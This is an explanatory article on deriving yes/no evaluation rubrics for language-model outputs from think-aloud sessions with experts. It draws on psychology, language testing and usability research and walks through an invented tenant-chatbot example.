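# Building evaluation rubrics from think-aloud sessions with people and language models

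## What the method does and where it comes from

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, examiners use them to score speaking tests, and AI developers use them to grade text from language models. One way to decide what goes into a rubric is to listen to people while they judge. In a think-aloud session, a person says their thoughts aloud while doing a task, which here is reading an output and judging how good it is. Researchers record and transcribe the session. They split the transcript into separate remarks, group the remarks about the same quality, and rewrite each group as yes-or-no questions. A person or a language model can then answer those questions about new outputs. Some recent versions add remarks from language models prompted to write down an assessor's thoughts.

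It is quicker to write a rubric at a desk, from a definition. SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written news summaries with human scores, defines a coherent summary as one that is "well-structured and well-organized" and builds from sentence to sentence into a body of information about a topic. An author who has only a definition, even an accurate one, may never think to check for a pronoun that could refer to two people, or for a summary that spends three sentences on one event and half a line on the next. Chu, Kim and Yi (2025), in *Think Together and Work Better*, argue that checklists written this way tend to stay coarse because the author looks at the definition and not at how the quality shows up in actual texts.

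A developer can also skip detailed criteria and ask the judge for one number. Two judges who both give a summary 3 out of 5 for fluency may have marked it down for different faults, and the number does not show which. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, point out that many things affect a quality as broad as fluency, so judgments based on a single score can easily become inconsistent. The number also gives the developer little help in repairing the summaries. *Ask, Don’t Judge*, a conference paper on yes/no questions for AI evaluation, describes language models' overall scores as often opaque and hard to debug.

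### One remark, from speech to question

In this invented example, a tenant tells a chatbot that she moved out six weeks ago and her landlord has not returned her deposit, and asks how to get it back. The chatbot replies that landlords must return a deposit within 30 days of a tenancy ending. It suggests that she phone the landlord to ask for it, and says she can take him to court if he refuses. The developer wants to grade such replies for helpfulness, and defines a helpful reply as one that helps the user do what she set out to do. Helpfulness here is a *dimension*, a broad quality chosen in advance. The reply does quite well by this definition alone.

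The developer then asks a housing adviser to think aloud as she reads the reply. At one point she says, "Thirty days... well, where does she live? That isn't the rule everywhere." The transcript of everything she says is a *verbal protocol*. Because she speaks while reading, this is a *concurrent* think-aloud. If she had graded the reply in silence and recalled her thoughts afterwards, it would have been a *retrospective* one.

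An analyst takes a *statement* from the protocol, meaning a single remark about something the adviser attended to. Here, the remark is that the reply gives a deadline without establishing which law applies to the tenant. Other advisers make similar remarks. One complains that a different reply sent the tenant to a deposit scheme that exists only in another country, and another is pleased that a reply began by asking for the tenant's city. The analyst groups these statements and names the quality they share, called a *criterion*. In this case, it is whether the advice fits the law where the tenant lives. The analyst then writes a *rubric question* to test it: "Does the reply make clear that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives?" A yes counts in a reply's favour, and the reply about the 30 days gets a no.

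All the rubric questions for one dimension make up a *checklist*, and a language model that answers them is a *judge model*. The usual score is the share of yes answers, so 15 yes answers out of 20 give 0.75. Readers can explain a low score by looking up the questions that were answered no. Terms vary between papers. Chu and colleagues call a statement an "attribute" and a criterion a "component", while Lee and colleagues call criteria "sub-dimensions".

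The adviser thought of the question about location because she was looking at a reply that had got it wrong, though a lawyer writing at a desk might have thought of it anyway. The method is based on the expectation that reading replies will reveal faults that rubric authors would otherwise miss, and will do so often enough to justify the work of recording people.

### Speech as data

The practice of recording people's thoughts comes from psychology. Behaviourists distrusted what people said about their own minds, and this distrust persisted after behaviourism lost its dominance. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) quote the psychologist Karl Lashley, who wrote in 1923 that introspection "may make the preliminary survey" but that objective measurement must follow. Ericsson and Simon thought this compromise had done harm, because researchers who wanted only hints from their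 subjects saw no need to work out how to collect such reports properly, and published few details of what they had done. Experimenters were also inconsistent, since they would dismiss a subject's account of her reasoning but accept her "yes" or "no" in the same experiment as hard data.

They proposed to treat speech as a kind of measurement, like response times or eye movements, and to build a theory of how people produce it. In their model, short-term memory holds the small amount a person is attending to at a given moment, and a person who thinks aloud voices some of it. Steps that have become automatic through practice leave nothing in short-term memory to report, which is a problem when the method calls for experienced judges. Retrospective reports depend on what remains in short-term memory or has passed into long-term memory, so the length of the delay matters a good deal.

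The researcher infers what speakers attended to from what they say, so speakers don't have to describe their own minds correctly. Unprompted remarks support this inference better than agreement with an experimenter's question. Ericsson and Simon compare a subject who says yes when asked whether she used a certain subgoal with one who mentions the subgoal unprompted. The first could say yes without remembering the subgoal, but it is harder to explain why the second would mention it unless she had it in mind. Similarly, an adviser who asks where the tenant lives without being prompted gives better evidence that she considered location than one who agrees, when asked, that location matters.

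Rubric builders need less from speech than psychologists do. They want a list of candidate criteria to test against scores, which is close to Lashley's preliminary survey. A remark that played no part in the adviser's judgment may still lead to a good question, but a checklist full of such questions would be a poor record of how she judges.

### Scales from theory and scales from samples

The method's approach to rubrics draws most on language testing, the field that designs and studies examinations in a second or foreign language. Examiners score essays and interviews on rating scales, and each level of a scale needs a written description. Drawing on that literature, Chu and colleagues distinguish scales based on an established theory or guideline from scales based on samples of performance. Fulcher, Davidson and Kemp (2011), in *Effective rating scale development for speaking tests*, make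 a slightly different distinction, between designers who order descriptions along a single scale and rely on trained judges to agree where each belongs, and designers who start from observations of how people perform.

The empirically derived, binary-choice, boundary-definition scale, a design based on samples, was a forerunner of the yes/no checklist. Its designers look for what separates samples at neighbouring score levels and turn each difference into an either/or choice. A rater makes two or three of these choices to reach a score. Each scale, however, suits only one task and one population of test takers. Dawson (2016), in *In-House Rating Scale Development*, observes that published scales often fail to suit a particular assessment, but that a sound new one takes a long time to develop, especially for people without experience or guidance.

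From about 1990, researchers also began to record essay raters thinking aloud, broadly following Ericsson and Simon's method. Lumley (2002) reviews this work in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*. Cumming (1990) sorted raters' comments into 28 categories. The three scores that raters had to award, for content, language use and rhetorical organisation, covered twenty of these categories. The other eight concerned how raters managed their own work.

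Lumley then recorded four experienced raters as they scored 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. The scale described six levels in each of four categories, including grammatical control. The raters tried to follow its wording closely, but their first intuitive impression of a text also influenced them strongly, and they found ways to cope when the wording did not cover what they saw. Their scores agreed reasonably well, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.71 to 0.91, but Lumley still found the relation between the scale's contents and the quality of the texts unclear. He had chosen texts with surprising scores, hoping to draw out more comments, so the study is better evidence that a scale can fail to cover what raters see than of how often this happens. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud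 Protocols*, a summary of several studies of essay scoring, reports that raters with different levels of agreement on scores also consider different aspects of the essay.

A 2022 study by Wu, which Chu and colleagues built on, combined the two practices of recording raters and building scales from samples. Teachers and other experts read sample essays and said aloud which features of the text were relevant to each dimension, and Wu consolidated their remarks into a detailed rubric for English writing.

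### From essay scales to language models

CheckEval, which Lee and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024, scores texts with a checklist and a judge model. People choose the dimensions to score and define the parts of each. For the fluency of a summary, the parts are correct grammar, complete sentences and accurate spelling. Lee and colleagues wrote one question for each part, had the language model GPT-4 propose more specific questions, and removed any that were unclear, redundant or irrelevant. In a revised version from October 2025, a model also does the filtering, but people still choose the parts. When the researchers left that choice entirely to language models, the results often didn't match the definitions, for instance because they mixed up coherence and fluency.

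Chu and colleagues objected to the hand-made parts because they limit the checklist to what a few people thought to include, working from definitions rather than texts. Their own system, InteractEval, takes its criteria from think-aloud sessions. Two participants with a background in journalism and two university teachers of English writing read sample news summaries with the scores earlier annotators had given, and said aloud why they thought each summary had earned its score. Four language models received the same materials and a prompt to write down their thoughts as an assessor, which Chu and colleagues call thinking aloud only for convenience. GPT-4 drew up criteria from the combined statements, sorted the statements under them, and wrote yes/no questions for a judge model to answer.

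InteractEval is only partly sample-based, because its dimensions came from SummEval, the participants could see the definitions, and the models were prompted to avoid mentioning anything specific to the samples. The two systems also differ in who chooses the criteria. In Lee and colleagues' system people choose them, while in Chu and colleagues' system GPT-4 does so after people and models have contributed ideas.

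In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) implement both systems in software. They classify CheckEval as top-down because it works from dimensions to questions, and they give InteractEval its own category. They also have a bottom-up category for checklists that start from reviews or user feedback. Where such feedback already exists, using it takes less work than running think-aloud sessions, but people write it after the fact and usually for some other purpose.

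### Grading and training with the same questions

Rubrics for language models were first used mainly for grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how they also became part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for good outputs, and training makes such outputs more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, but software can't check advice to a tenant in the same way. Developers have increasingly used rubrics for such tasks, especially since 2025. A judge model answers the rubric's questions about an output, and its answers become the reward. A model can also use the questions without any training, by rewriting an output to fix the problems behind each "no" answer.

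Training requires many criteria, and experts are expensive. For HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Chen and colleagues regard cost as the basic limit on rubrics that experts write by hand, and describe dozens of systems in which language models write the criteria instead. Some of these systems derive criteria from a description of the task, and others extract them from sample outputs, for example by comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. Language testers faced the same choice between theory and samples when they designed rating scales.

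Omissions do more harm in training than in grading. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a poor rubric can mislead the models that assign rewards, not just fail to help them. Suppose the developer of the tenant chatbot leaves the question about location off the helpfulness checklist. If the checklist is used only for grading, some bad replies get good scores. If it also supplies the reward, a reply that presents 30 days as the rule everywhere can earn as much as one that first asks where the tenant lives, and nothing in training steers the chatbot towards asking.

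## Choosing the judges and the outputs they will talk about

The checklist for the tenant chatbot will include a question about location only if someone mentions location while judging the replies. The developer's choice of judges, replies and instructions affects how likely that is. A housing adviser is more likely to mention it than a software engineer, but even the adviser may not if every reply in the set gets the law right.

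### Who judges

Chu and colleagues matched their judges to the texts. Their news panel included a journalist who had generated news articles with AI, a doctoral student researching digital and AI journalism, and two university lecturers in English writing. The researchers expected the two journalism specialists to concentrate on news content and the lecturers to concentrate on language. For a second test, on essays by English learners, they recruited three lecturers in English writing and a doctoral student in applied linguistics. They compared people's statements with language models' statements but didn't compare the two specialties, so their analysis can't confirm that the journalism specialists and the lecturers noticed different things.

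Firmer evidence about expertise comes from usability research, which looks for faults that make software hard to use. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) includes data on three groups of evaluators who inspected an automated telephone banking system. On average, an evaluator without special training found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and someone with expertise in both usability and that kind of system found 60%. For the tenant chatbot, the best judge might similarly be a housing adviser who has also reviewed a lot of chatbot replies.

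Experts have blind spots too. A very experienced adviser may check some things by habit and so, on Ericsson and Simon's account, have nothing to report about them. Tenants would notice other faults, such as a legal term they don't understand. Szymanski and colleagues directly compared the criteria of experts, lay users and a language model.

### How many judges

If each judge has a probability *p* of mentioning a given criterion, the probability that at least one of *n* judges mentions it is

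$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.3, a judge misses the criterion with probability 0.7. All four judges on a panel miss it with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the panel finds it with probability 0.76. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance that one judge mentions it | 2 judges | 4 judges | 6 judges | 10 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
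| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to 11 usability studies, mostly with very good results. The average value of *p* was 0.31, but for a large office suite it was only 0.12. These figures are for finding faults in software, so the chance that a judge mentions a criterion could be higher or lower.

The formula assumes that every criterion is equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that half of the criteria are obvious, with *p* at 0.5, and half are subtle, with *p* at 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but four judges would find only 64% of the criteria. Ten judges would find 83%, where the formula predicts 97%. Nearly all the missed criteria would be subtle ones, which the developer is also least likely to think of on her own.

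The formula also assumes that judges are independent, meaning that one judge's remarks don't affect the chance that another makes the same remark. Judges who hear each other break this assumption, and Chu and colleagues avoided this by having each expert speak separately. The analyst can also break it. Nielsen and Landauer point out that an experimenter may miss a problem the first time a user runs into it and recognise it only when it comes up again. Similarly, an analyst may pass over an adviser's vague "well, where does she live?" until another adviser complains about the wrong country's deposit scheme.

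Judges from different professions don't all have the same chance *p* of noticing a given fault. If only journalism specialists would notice a certain fault, the news panel had two people who could find it. With *p* at 0.3 for each of them, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.51, compared with 0.76 if four judges could. Two people per specialty is also fewer than the three or four that Nielsen (2000) advises usability testers to recruit from each group when they study two distinct groups of users.

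Chu and colleagues chose four judges to limit the influence of any one person's quirks, and they also built checklists from each expert's statements alone. A single expert's statements clustered around a few topics and left others out entirely, while the four experts' combined statements were spread more evenly. On average, the four-person checklists also agreed better with human scores than the single-person ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for any dimension. One possible reason is that Chu and colleagues allowed at most five criteria per dimension, however many statements they had collected, which may keep much of what extra judges contribute out of the checklist.

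### When to stop adding judges

The developer can also use the sessions to decide when to stop recruiting judges. After grouping the statements, she counts how many new criteria each judge adds. The count depends on the order of the judges, since everything the first one mentions is new, so Nielsen and Landauer recommend averaging over many orders. If the total number of criteria is still rising steeply at the last judge, she should recruit more.

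She can also estimate how many criteria remain. Let *F*₁ be the average number of criteria that one judge mentions, and *F*₂ the average number that a pair of judges mentions between them. Nielsen and Landauer derive two estimates from the discovery formula, where *N* is the total number of criteria that judges like these would eventually mention:

$$p = 2 - \frac{F_2}{F_1} \qquad N = \frac{F_1}{p}$$

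Suppose that one judge mentions 12 criteria on average, and that two judges together mention 20 different ones. Then *p* is 2 − 20/12, or 0.33, and *N* is 36. Four judges should have found about 29 of the 36, and a fifth would add about two more. With results from three or more judges, she can fit the whole curve instead of relying on two averages.

Small panels give rough estimates of the total. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the standard deviation of these estimates was 21% of the number of problems observed with four people and 9% with six. A simpler sign that a panel may have missed criteria is a large number that only one judge mentions. In the test of the office package, 15 users found 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user. The fitted formula, which tends to give slightly low totals, put the total at 166.

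All these estimates concern what similar judges would say about the same outputs. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains the equivalent limit for software, where five users reveal 85% only of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only on the tasks tested. When a panel stops producing new criteria, it may therefore need different outputs, in which case more judges of the same kind won't help much.

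### Which outputs to show them

Judges can praise or criticise only what they see, so the outputs should range from poor to excellent. If all of them are poor, judges may spend the session on garbled sentences and never reach the finer faults that separate a decent summary from an excellent one. A checklist based only on good outputs may have no question about garbled sentences. Middling outputs help show what separates neighbouring scores, which designers of sample-based language tests also look for. Chu and colleagues gave their experts four summaries for each dimension, with scores from different parts of the range.

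Samples with a wide range of scores may not have a wide range of faults. Two summaries may both score 2 for coherence, one because it tells events out of order and the other because the reader can't tell who "he" is. With only four samples, a panel will see few of the ways a summary can earn a 2.

The discovery formula applies to outputs too. A fault that occurs in one output in ten has a 34% chance of appearing among four outputs picked at random, and an 88% chance of appearing among twenty. Suppose four judges all read the same four outputs, and each judge who sees the fault mentions it with probability 0.3. The chance that anyone mentions it is 0.34 × 0.76, or about 26%, and adding judges can't raise it above 34%. If each judge reads a different four outputs, the chance rises to 35% with no extra reading per person. But the developer then can't compare what different judges say about the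 same text, so she might give each judge some outputs that everyone reads and some that only that judge reads.

In *Rating Scales Derived From Student Samples* (Turner and Upshur, 2002), three teams built three rating scales from two samples of writing by students of English as a second language. The contents of the scales varied considerably, although all the teams had similar ideas of what writing ability involves. Each team then used its own scale to rate a different set of compositions. The sample used to build a scale had a major effect on the ratings, and the team that built it had only a minor one. The study didn't test every pairing of team and sample, and it can't show which features of a sample matter because it compared only two. Still, the result suggests that a developer should take at least as much care over choosing outputs as over recruiting judges.

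It also suggests that people can write rather different scales and still arrive at similar scores. That is reassuring for a developer who only wants a score, but less so for one who uses the "no" answers to decide what to fix. The people involved do affect the criteria. In *Listening to the Voices of Rating Scale Developers*, Turner (2000) studied one team of teachers and identified moments when the members' actions, or their use of the writing sample, influenced the criteria.

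If nobody has scored the outputs, a developer can still get a rough spread of quality by taking replies from both a weak model and a strong one, or by having one person quickly sort a large batch into good, middling and poor. She should also vary the requests, since replies about deposits won't show how the chatbot handles questions about eviction. Outputs that puzzled earlier graders, like the texts Lumley chose, are useful too, but they shouldn't make up the whole set.

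### Criteria before and after seeing outputs

The developer could ask judges to list their criteria before they read anything. This is quick, and the list won't depend on which replies happen to be in a small sample. But it may leave out faults that judges notice only when they read a reply, such as the missing question about location.

People also revise the criteria they already have. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who had built software with language models at work. The participants used EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks on a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The user then marks individual outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

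GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, produced the outputs. Its task was to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had 100 of these outputs and up to 40 minutes to create a set of checks, and they thought aloud as they worked. Shankar and colleagues took notes, transcribed the sessions and sorted the remarks into themes.

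They found that grading changed the participants' criteria, and called this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to reconsider the rule about hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

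Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Two participants chose to grade between five and ten outputs before selecting any criteria, and both found this very useful. One of them discovered rules that the model's instructions didn't mention. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the study's tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Participants who had graded first still went on refining their criteria.

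Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking rubric as they find common errors in students' work. Their study can't test this, because participants didn't have time to repeat the process. It also involved few people, all experienced developers. Most participants began with GPT-4's suggestions, so some changes may have been people replacing the model's criteria with their own. The participant who graded first still changed criteria, which is better evidence that drift doesn't depend on those suggestions.

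Drift can improve a rubric or weaken it. An adviser who adds a criterion about location after reading a misleading reply has learned something about what tenants need. Someone who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that the rule was too strict, or may have got used to a weak model. If advisers read twenty replies that all state a deadline without asking where the tenant lives, they may come to see this as normal and stop mentioning it. Including some excellent replies, perhaps written by a person, gives them something better to compare with.

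A developer can plan the session to allow for drift. She can ask for criteria both before and after the judge reads the outputs, to see which criteria the outputs prompted, although listing criteria first may direct the judge's attention to them. She can give judges the outputs in different orders, so that the same reply doesn't always come first, when judges' standards are least settled. She should also let them return to earlier outputs, because one of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. If the chatbot later runs on a new model, she should also show judges some of the new model's replies, which may contain faults that the old ones didn't.

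### Showing or hiding existing scores

If other people have already scored the outputs, the developer must decide whether to show the judges those scores. Chu and colleagues showed their experts the scores and asked them to explain them. On a video call, each expert took the role of an assessor and discussed one dimension at a time. The experts had the definition of each dimension and four news articles with their summaries and scores.

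Showing the experts the scores keeps the discussion on what the checklist has to predict. Chu and colleagues tested their checklists by comparing the results with SummEval's human scores, so an expert's explanation of a summary's score was more useful to them than the expert's own verdict on the summary. The scores also give all the experts a common scale, so even one who thinks nearly all machine-written summaries are bad can say what separates a 2 from a 4.

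The drawback is that the expert is explaining other people's judgment, and no annotator may have given the score in question. Each SummEval score is the average of three annotators' ratings, and each essay score is the average of two. If annotators give a summary 2, 3 and 5 for coherence, its score is 3.3. An expert who tries to explain that score may point to a moderate fault, when one annotator saw a serious fault and another saw none. An expert who disagrees with a score may still look for reasons to justify it, because the task is to explain it. Explaining a score also differs from voicing thoughts as they occur, and it may change the expert's thinking.

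If the scores are hidden, judges talk about their own judgments. They can also score the outputs themselves, which lets the developer see where they disagree with the earlier annotators. Their criteria may then predict the existing scores less well, because their standards may differ from the annotators'. Chu and colleagues showed the scores in all their sessions, so we can't tell from their results how much showing them helped.

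Whether to show judges the existing scores depends on what the rubric is for. Showing the scores makes sense when the aim is to reproduce them, as it was for Chu and colleagues. The developer of the tenant chatbot wants to know what housing advisers value in a reply, so she should let them judge without seeing anyone else's scores. A session can also combine the two approaches. The judge thinks aloud and gives a score, then sees the existing score and comments on any difference. The transcript should mark when the judge saw the existing score, so that the analyst can separate the judge's own reasons from explanations of other people's scores.

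## Instructing people to think aloud and recording what they say

The developer could ask the housing adviser to say whatever comes to mind as she reads a reply, or to explain why the reply is good or bad. Explaining requires extra thinking, which may change what she notices.

### Three levels of speech

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can say aloud the thoughts they are attending to without changing the course of their thinking, unless the instruction asks for information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to. On this basis, the model divides speech into three levels, which Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) describe in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*.

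At Level 1, the person voices a thought that is already in words, such as a running total in mental arithmetic. At Level 2, she has the thought but not the words for it. For example, an adviser might sense that a reply moves too quickly from a phone call to a court case, and say "that's a big leap". Finding the words takes time but, according to this three-level model, adds no new information. At Level 3, she says something that was not in her attention, such as the reason for a choice or a comment on a feature the researcher told her to watch for. She has to retrieve this from memory or work it out on the spot, which displaces what she would otherwise have been thinking about.

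People who voice their thoughts without trying to inform anyone are hard to follow. In an example from Ericsson and Simon's *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), someone multiplying 24 by 36 says things like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". Someone explaining her working to a listener speaks in fuller sentences, corrects herself and fills in missing steps. She may also switch to a more orderly method because it is easier to explain.

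A transcript often doesn't show which level a remark belongs to. When the adviser says, "That isn't the rule everywhere," she may be voicing a thought as it occurs or explaining her question to the person listening. Six researchers at MeasuringU, a usability research firm, rated the same videos for the three levels and found they had interpreted the levels differently. The levels are therefore more useful for choosing an instruction than for labelling remarks afterwards.

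### How speaking affects performance

*Reactivity* is the change that speaking makes to the thinking or judgment under study. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people who speak during a task with people who do it in silence. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011). For plain think-aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence. All the procedures tended to make tasks take longer.

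Thinking aloud can affect performance in particular conditions even when its average effect is near zero. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes, half of them while thinking aloud, and found no significant overall difference in how many codes the groups broke or how long they took. But small side tasks interrupted most of the code-breaking, and the people thinking aloud took longer to deal with them (3.7 seconds compared with 3.4). The effect of thinking aloud on success also varied with the type of interruption, though not with time pressure. A developer can avoid such interruptions by asking judges to turn off their phones and email. Hertzum and Holmegaard also cite an experiment in which thinking aloud lowered success on spatial problems but not on verbal ones, which is mildly reassuring if the judges are reading text.

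Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis measured how well people performed tasks, so it doesn't show whether thinking aloud changes the content of evaluative judgments. The adviser's verdict on a reply can't be checked against an answer key, as an answer to 24 × 36 can. Thinking aloud might lead her to give more weight to legal accuracy and less to tone, and scoring answers as right or wrong wouldn't detect that change.

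Some evidence suggests that speaking can affect verdicts. In *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, Sauro and Lewis report on ten online usability studies in which people rated how easy each task had been. People who thought aloud gave ratings about 5% lower than those who worked in silence, although some of the studies showed the opposite. Rating a website's ease of use is closer than mental arithmetic to the adviser's task of judging a chatbot's advice, though the two still differ. If judges also score the outputs, a developer shouldn't assume that their scores would have been the same in silence.

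### Strict and relaxed sessions

In the strict or "classic" form of think-aloud, the researcher asks only for speech at Levels 1 and 2 and otherwise stays quiet. Usability testers mostly use a relaxed form, in which they also ask for reasons, feelings and opinions. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) gives examples of their questions, including "Did you notice this column?", which may draw attention to something the person had overlooked. But the strict form leaves out things that testers want to know. Ericsson and Simon explicitly excluded feelings from the thoughts they considered, yet an adviser's irritation at a patronising reply may lead to a useful criterion.

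In their 2009 study *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen compared both forms of thinking aloud with working in silence. According to a later article, *Usability Testing*, people thinking aloud in the relaxed way took longer over their tasks, moved around websites more and had a higher mental workload.

Chu and colleagues cite the same 2009 study for their claim that concurrent think-aloud has minimal impact on participants' behaviour. But they asked their experts to say why they believed each summary had received its score. Asking for reasons is a Level 3 instruction, even though the experts spoke while reviewing the summaries. The evidence that plain think-aloud leaves performance unchanged therefore doesn't apply to their instruction.

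Anyone who copies this instruction should treat the statements it produces as explanations that the experts composed for the researchers. These explanations can still lead to good questions, but asking for reasons may favour faults that are easy to describe, such as an unclear pronoun, over a general awkwardness that the expert can't explain. Even a neutral instruction doesn't guarantee that the reasons people give are the real reasons behind their judgments.

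People give some explanations even when the instruction is neutral. In four studies that described their sessions as strict, explanations and descriptions of problems made up 14% to 34% of what people said while working. Hertzum mentions one proposed reason: people know the aim is to assess a product, so they consider their reflections important. The adviser is likely to feel the same way. The developer can still save questions about reasons until the adviser has finished reading.

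### Running the session

The adviser needs to know what she is reading for, because a reader's purpose affects what she says. *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026) reviews experiments in which students read either to study or for entertainment. With factual texts, the students reading for entertainment made more evaluations and free associations, while those reading to study repeated, paraphrased and explained more. Similarly, an adviser who thinks she is checking replies for legal errors may say little about their tone. The developer should give every judge the same purpose in the same words.

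Someone other than the person who built the chatbot should moderate the session, because the adviser may soften her criticism if the builder is sitting beside her. Ericsson and Simon point out that people normally keep many thoughts to themselves around others, including their opinions of those present.

The session starts with a warm-up, because people who expect to explain their thoughts need practice in just voicing them. Ericsson and Simon recommend simple tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36. Hertzum and Holmegaard's participants multiplied 11 by 12, counted the windows in a friend's home from memory, named 20 animals, and took a pen apart and put it back together. The window task is good practice for Level 2, since most people will picture the rooms and have to put what they see into words.

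Researchers train people to think aloud in different ways. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* (2019) describes a mixture of traditional exercises and examples from the task. Examples from the task can be a problem when the aim is to discover criteria. Van den Broek warns that demonstrating think-aloud steers people towards the kind of response they have just heard. If the moderator demonstrates by complaining about a reply's length, the adviser may start to notice length. Demonstrating with an arithmetic problem avoids this risk. The adviser can then practise on one reply from outside the set, without feedback on what she noticed.

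The moderator then reads out the instruction. This wording, written for the tenant chatbot, follows the advice to keep the judge's attention on the task and not to ask for explanations:

> Please read each reply and decide how helpful it is to the tenant. As you do, say out loud whatever goes through your mind, as if you were talking to yourself. You don't need to explain anything or use full sentences, and there are no right or wrong comments. If you go quiet for a while, I'll remind you to keep talking.

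The instruction names the dimension, helpfulness, but no particular quality such as accuracy or tone. If the moderator asked the judges to comment on anything legally wrong, they would probably all mention the law, and the developer couldn't tell who would have done so unprompted.

In van den Broek's own studies, people spoke after every sentence. Frequent reports give the researcher more data and come closer to the moment of thought, but they interrupt reading. For a quality like coherence, which depends on how sentences fit together, stopping after each one could distort the judge's impression of it. It is probably better to let the adviser speak whenever she likes while reading, and to ask for her overall verdict at the end of each reply.

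When the adviser falls silent, the moderator says only "keep talking". Hertzum and Holmegaard did this after 30 seconds of silence, but their participants were breaking codes, not reading long replies. At 240 words a minute, an adviser reads 120 words in 30 seconds, so she could easily be silent for that long just because she is reading. Sauro and Lewis examined 27 usability videos and found that people spoke for only about a third of the task time. The moderator could wait until the adviser has plainly finished reading a passage, or extend the limit to a minute for long replies.

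### When to ask for reasons

A remark like "where does she live?" may be too short to turn into a rubric question, so the moderator will want to ask what the adviser meant. Asking immediately interrupts her reading, and asking at the end of each reply can affect how she reads the next one. Van den Broek makes this point about comprehension questions, which probably influence how people read later texts because they learn what sort of question to expect. If the moderator asks about the deadline after the first reply, the adviser may check the deadline in every later reply.

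The developer can avoid this by having the adviser go through all the replies before anyone asks her anything. The moderator then brings each reply back on screen, reads out one of her remarks and asks, "What were you thinking there?" This repeats her own words and suggests no answer. A question such as "Were you worried about which country she lives in?" would supply the criterion for her. She may have forgotten some of her thoughts by then, so the moderator should keep the set of replies short or split it over two sessions.

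### Recording and transcribing

Van den Broek prefers audio or video recordings to written responses, because speaking is quick and avoids the extra work of writing. A screen recording also helps, since it shows which part of a reply the adviser was looking at when she said "that's wrong". The developer should also keep the exact instruction, the order of the replies, any scores the adviser gave and everything the moderator said.

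The transcript should include every word, false start and silence, as well as sounds like "mmh". The analyst can remove these later, but adding any that were left out means listening to the recording again. The transcriber needs a rule for silences before starting, because the MeasuringU researchers found it unclear whether pauses between remarks counted as time spent thinking aloud. One workable rule is to note the length of any pause of three seconds or more. A pause before a criticism may mean that the adviser was reading, thinking or wondering how blunt to be, and the screen recording sometimes helps to tell these apart.

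Each remark also needs a label showing how it came about. An invented transcript for the tenant's deposit might contain these entries:

| Time | What the adviser said | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 0:08 | "Six weeks, okay, deposit..." | Unprompted, while reading |
| 0:15 | "Thirty days... (4 s) well, where does she live? That isn't the rule everywhere." | Unprompted, while reading |
| 0:58 | "Phone him, then court. That's a big leap." | After a reminder to keep talking |
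| 31:20 | "If she quotes the wrong deadline, he'll just ignore her." | Answer to a question, reply on screen |

The last remark explains why the location matters, and would help someone write a good question about it. But the adviser made it half an hour after first reading the reply, and only because the moderator asked. The labels let an analyst use such remarks to interpret earlier ones without counting them as things the adviser noticed unprompted, whether people or software sort the remarks.

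### Speaking during or after the task

The adviser could also read and grade everything in silence and talk through her thoughts afterwards, which is called retrospective think-aloud. Hertzum's review combines 42 comparisons of concurrent and retrospective think-aloud from 29 usability studies. Testers found about the same number of problems either way, and people's success at their tasks didn't differ significantly. Some of the studies used the relaxed form, so relaxed speech doesn't always affect how well people do.

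The content of their speech probably did differ. In the four strict studies mentioned earlier, explanations and descriptions of problems made up 32% to 50% of retrospective remarks, compared with 14% to 34% of concurrent ones. The studies varied so much that the pooled difference wasn't statistically significant. Retrospective sessions can also take much longer. In one of the comparisons, they averaged 87 minutes, compared with 50 for concurrent sessions, because people did the tasks first and then talked while watching a recording of themselves.

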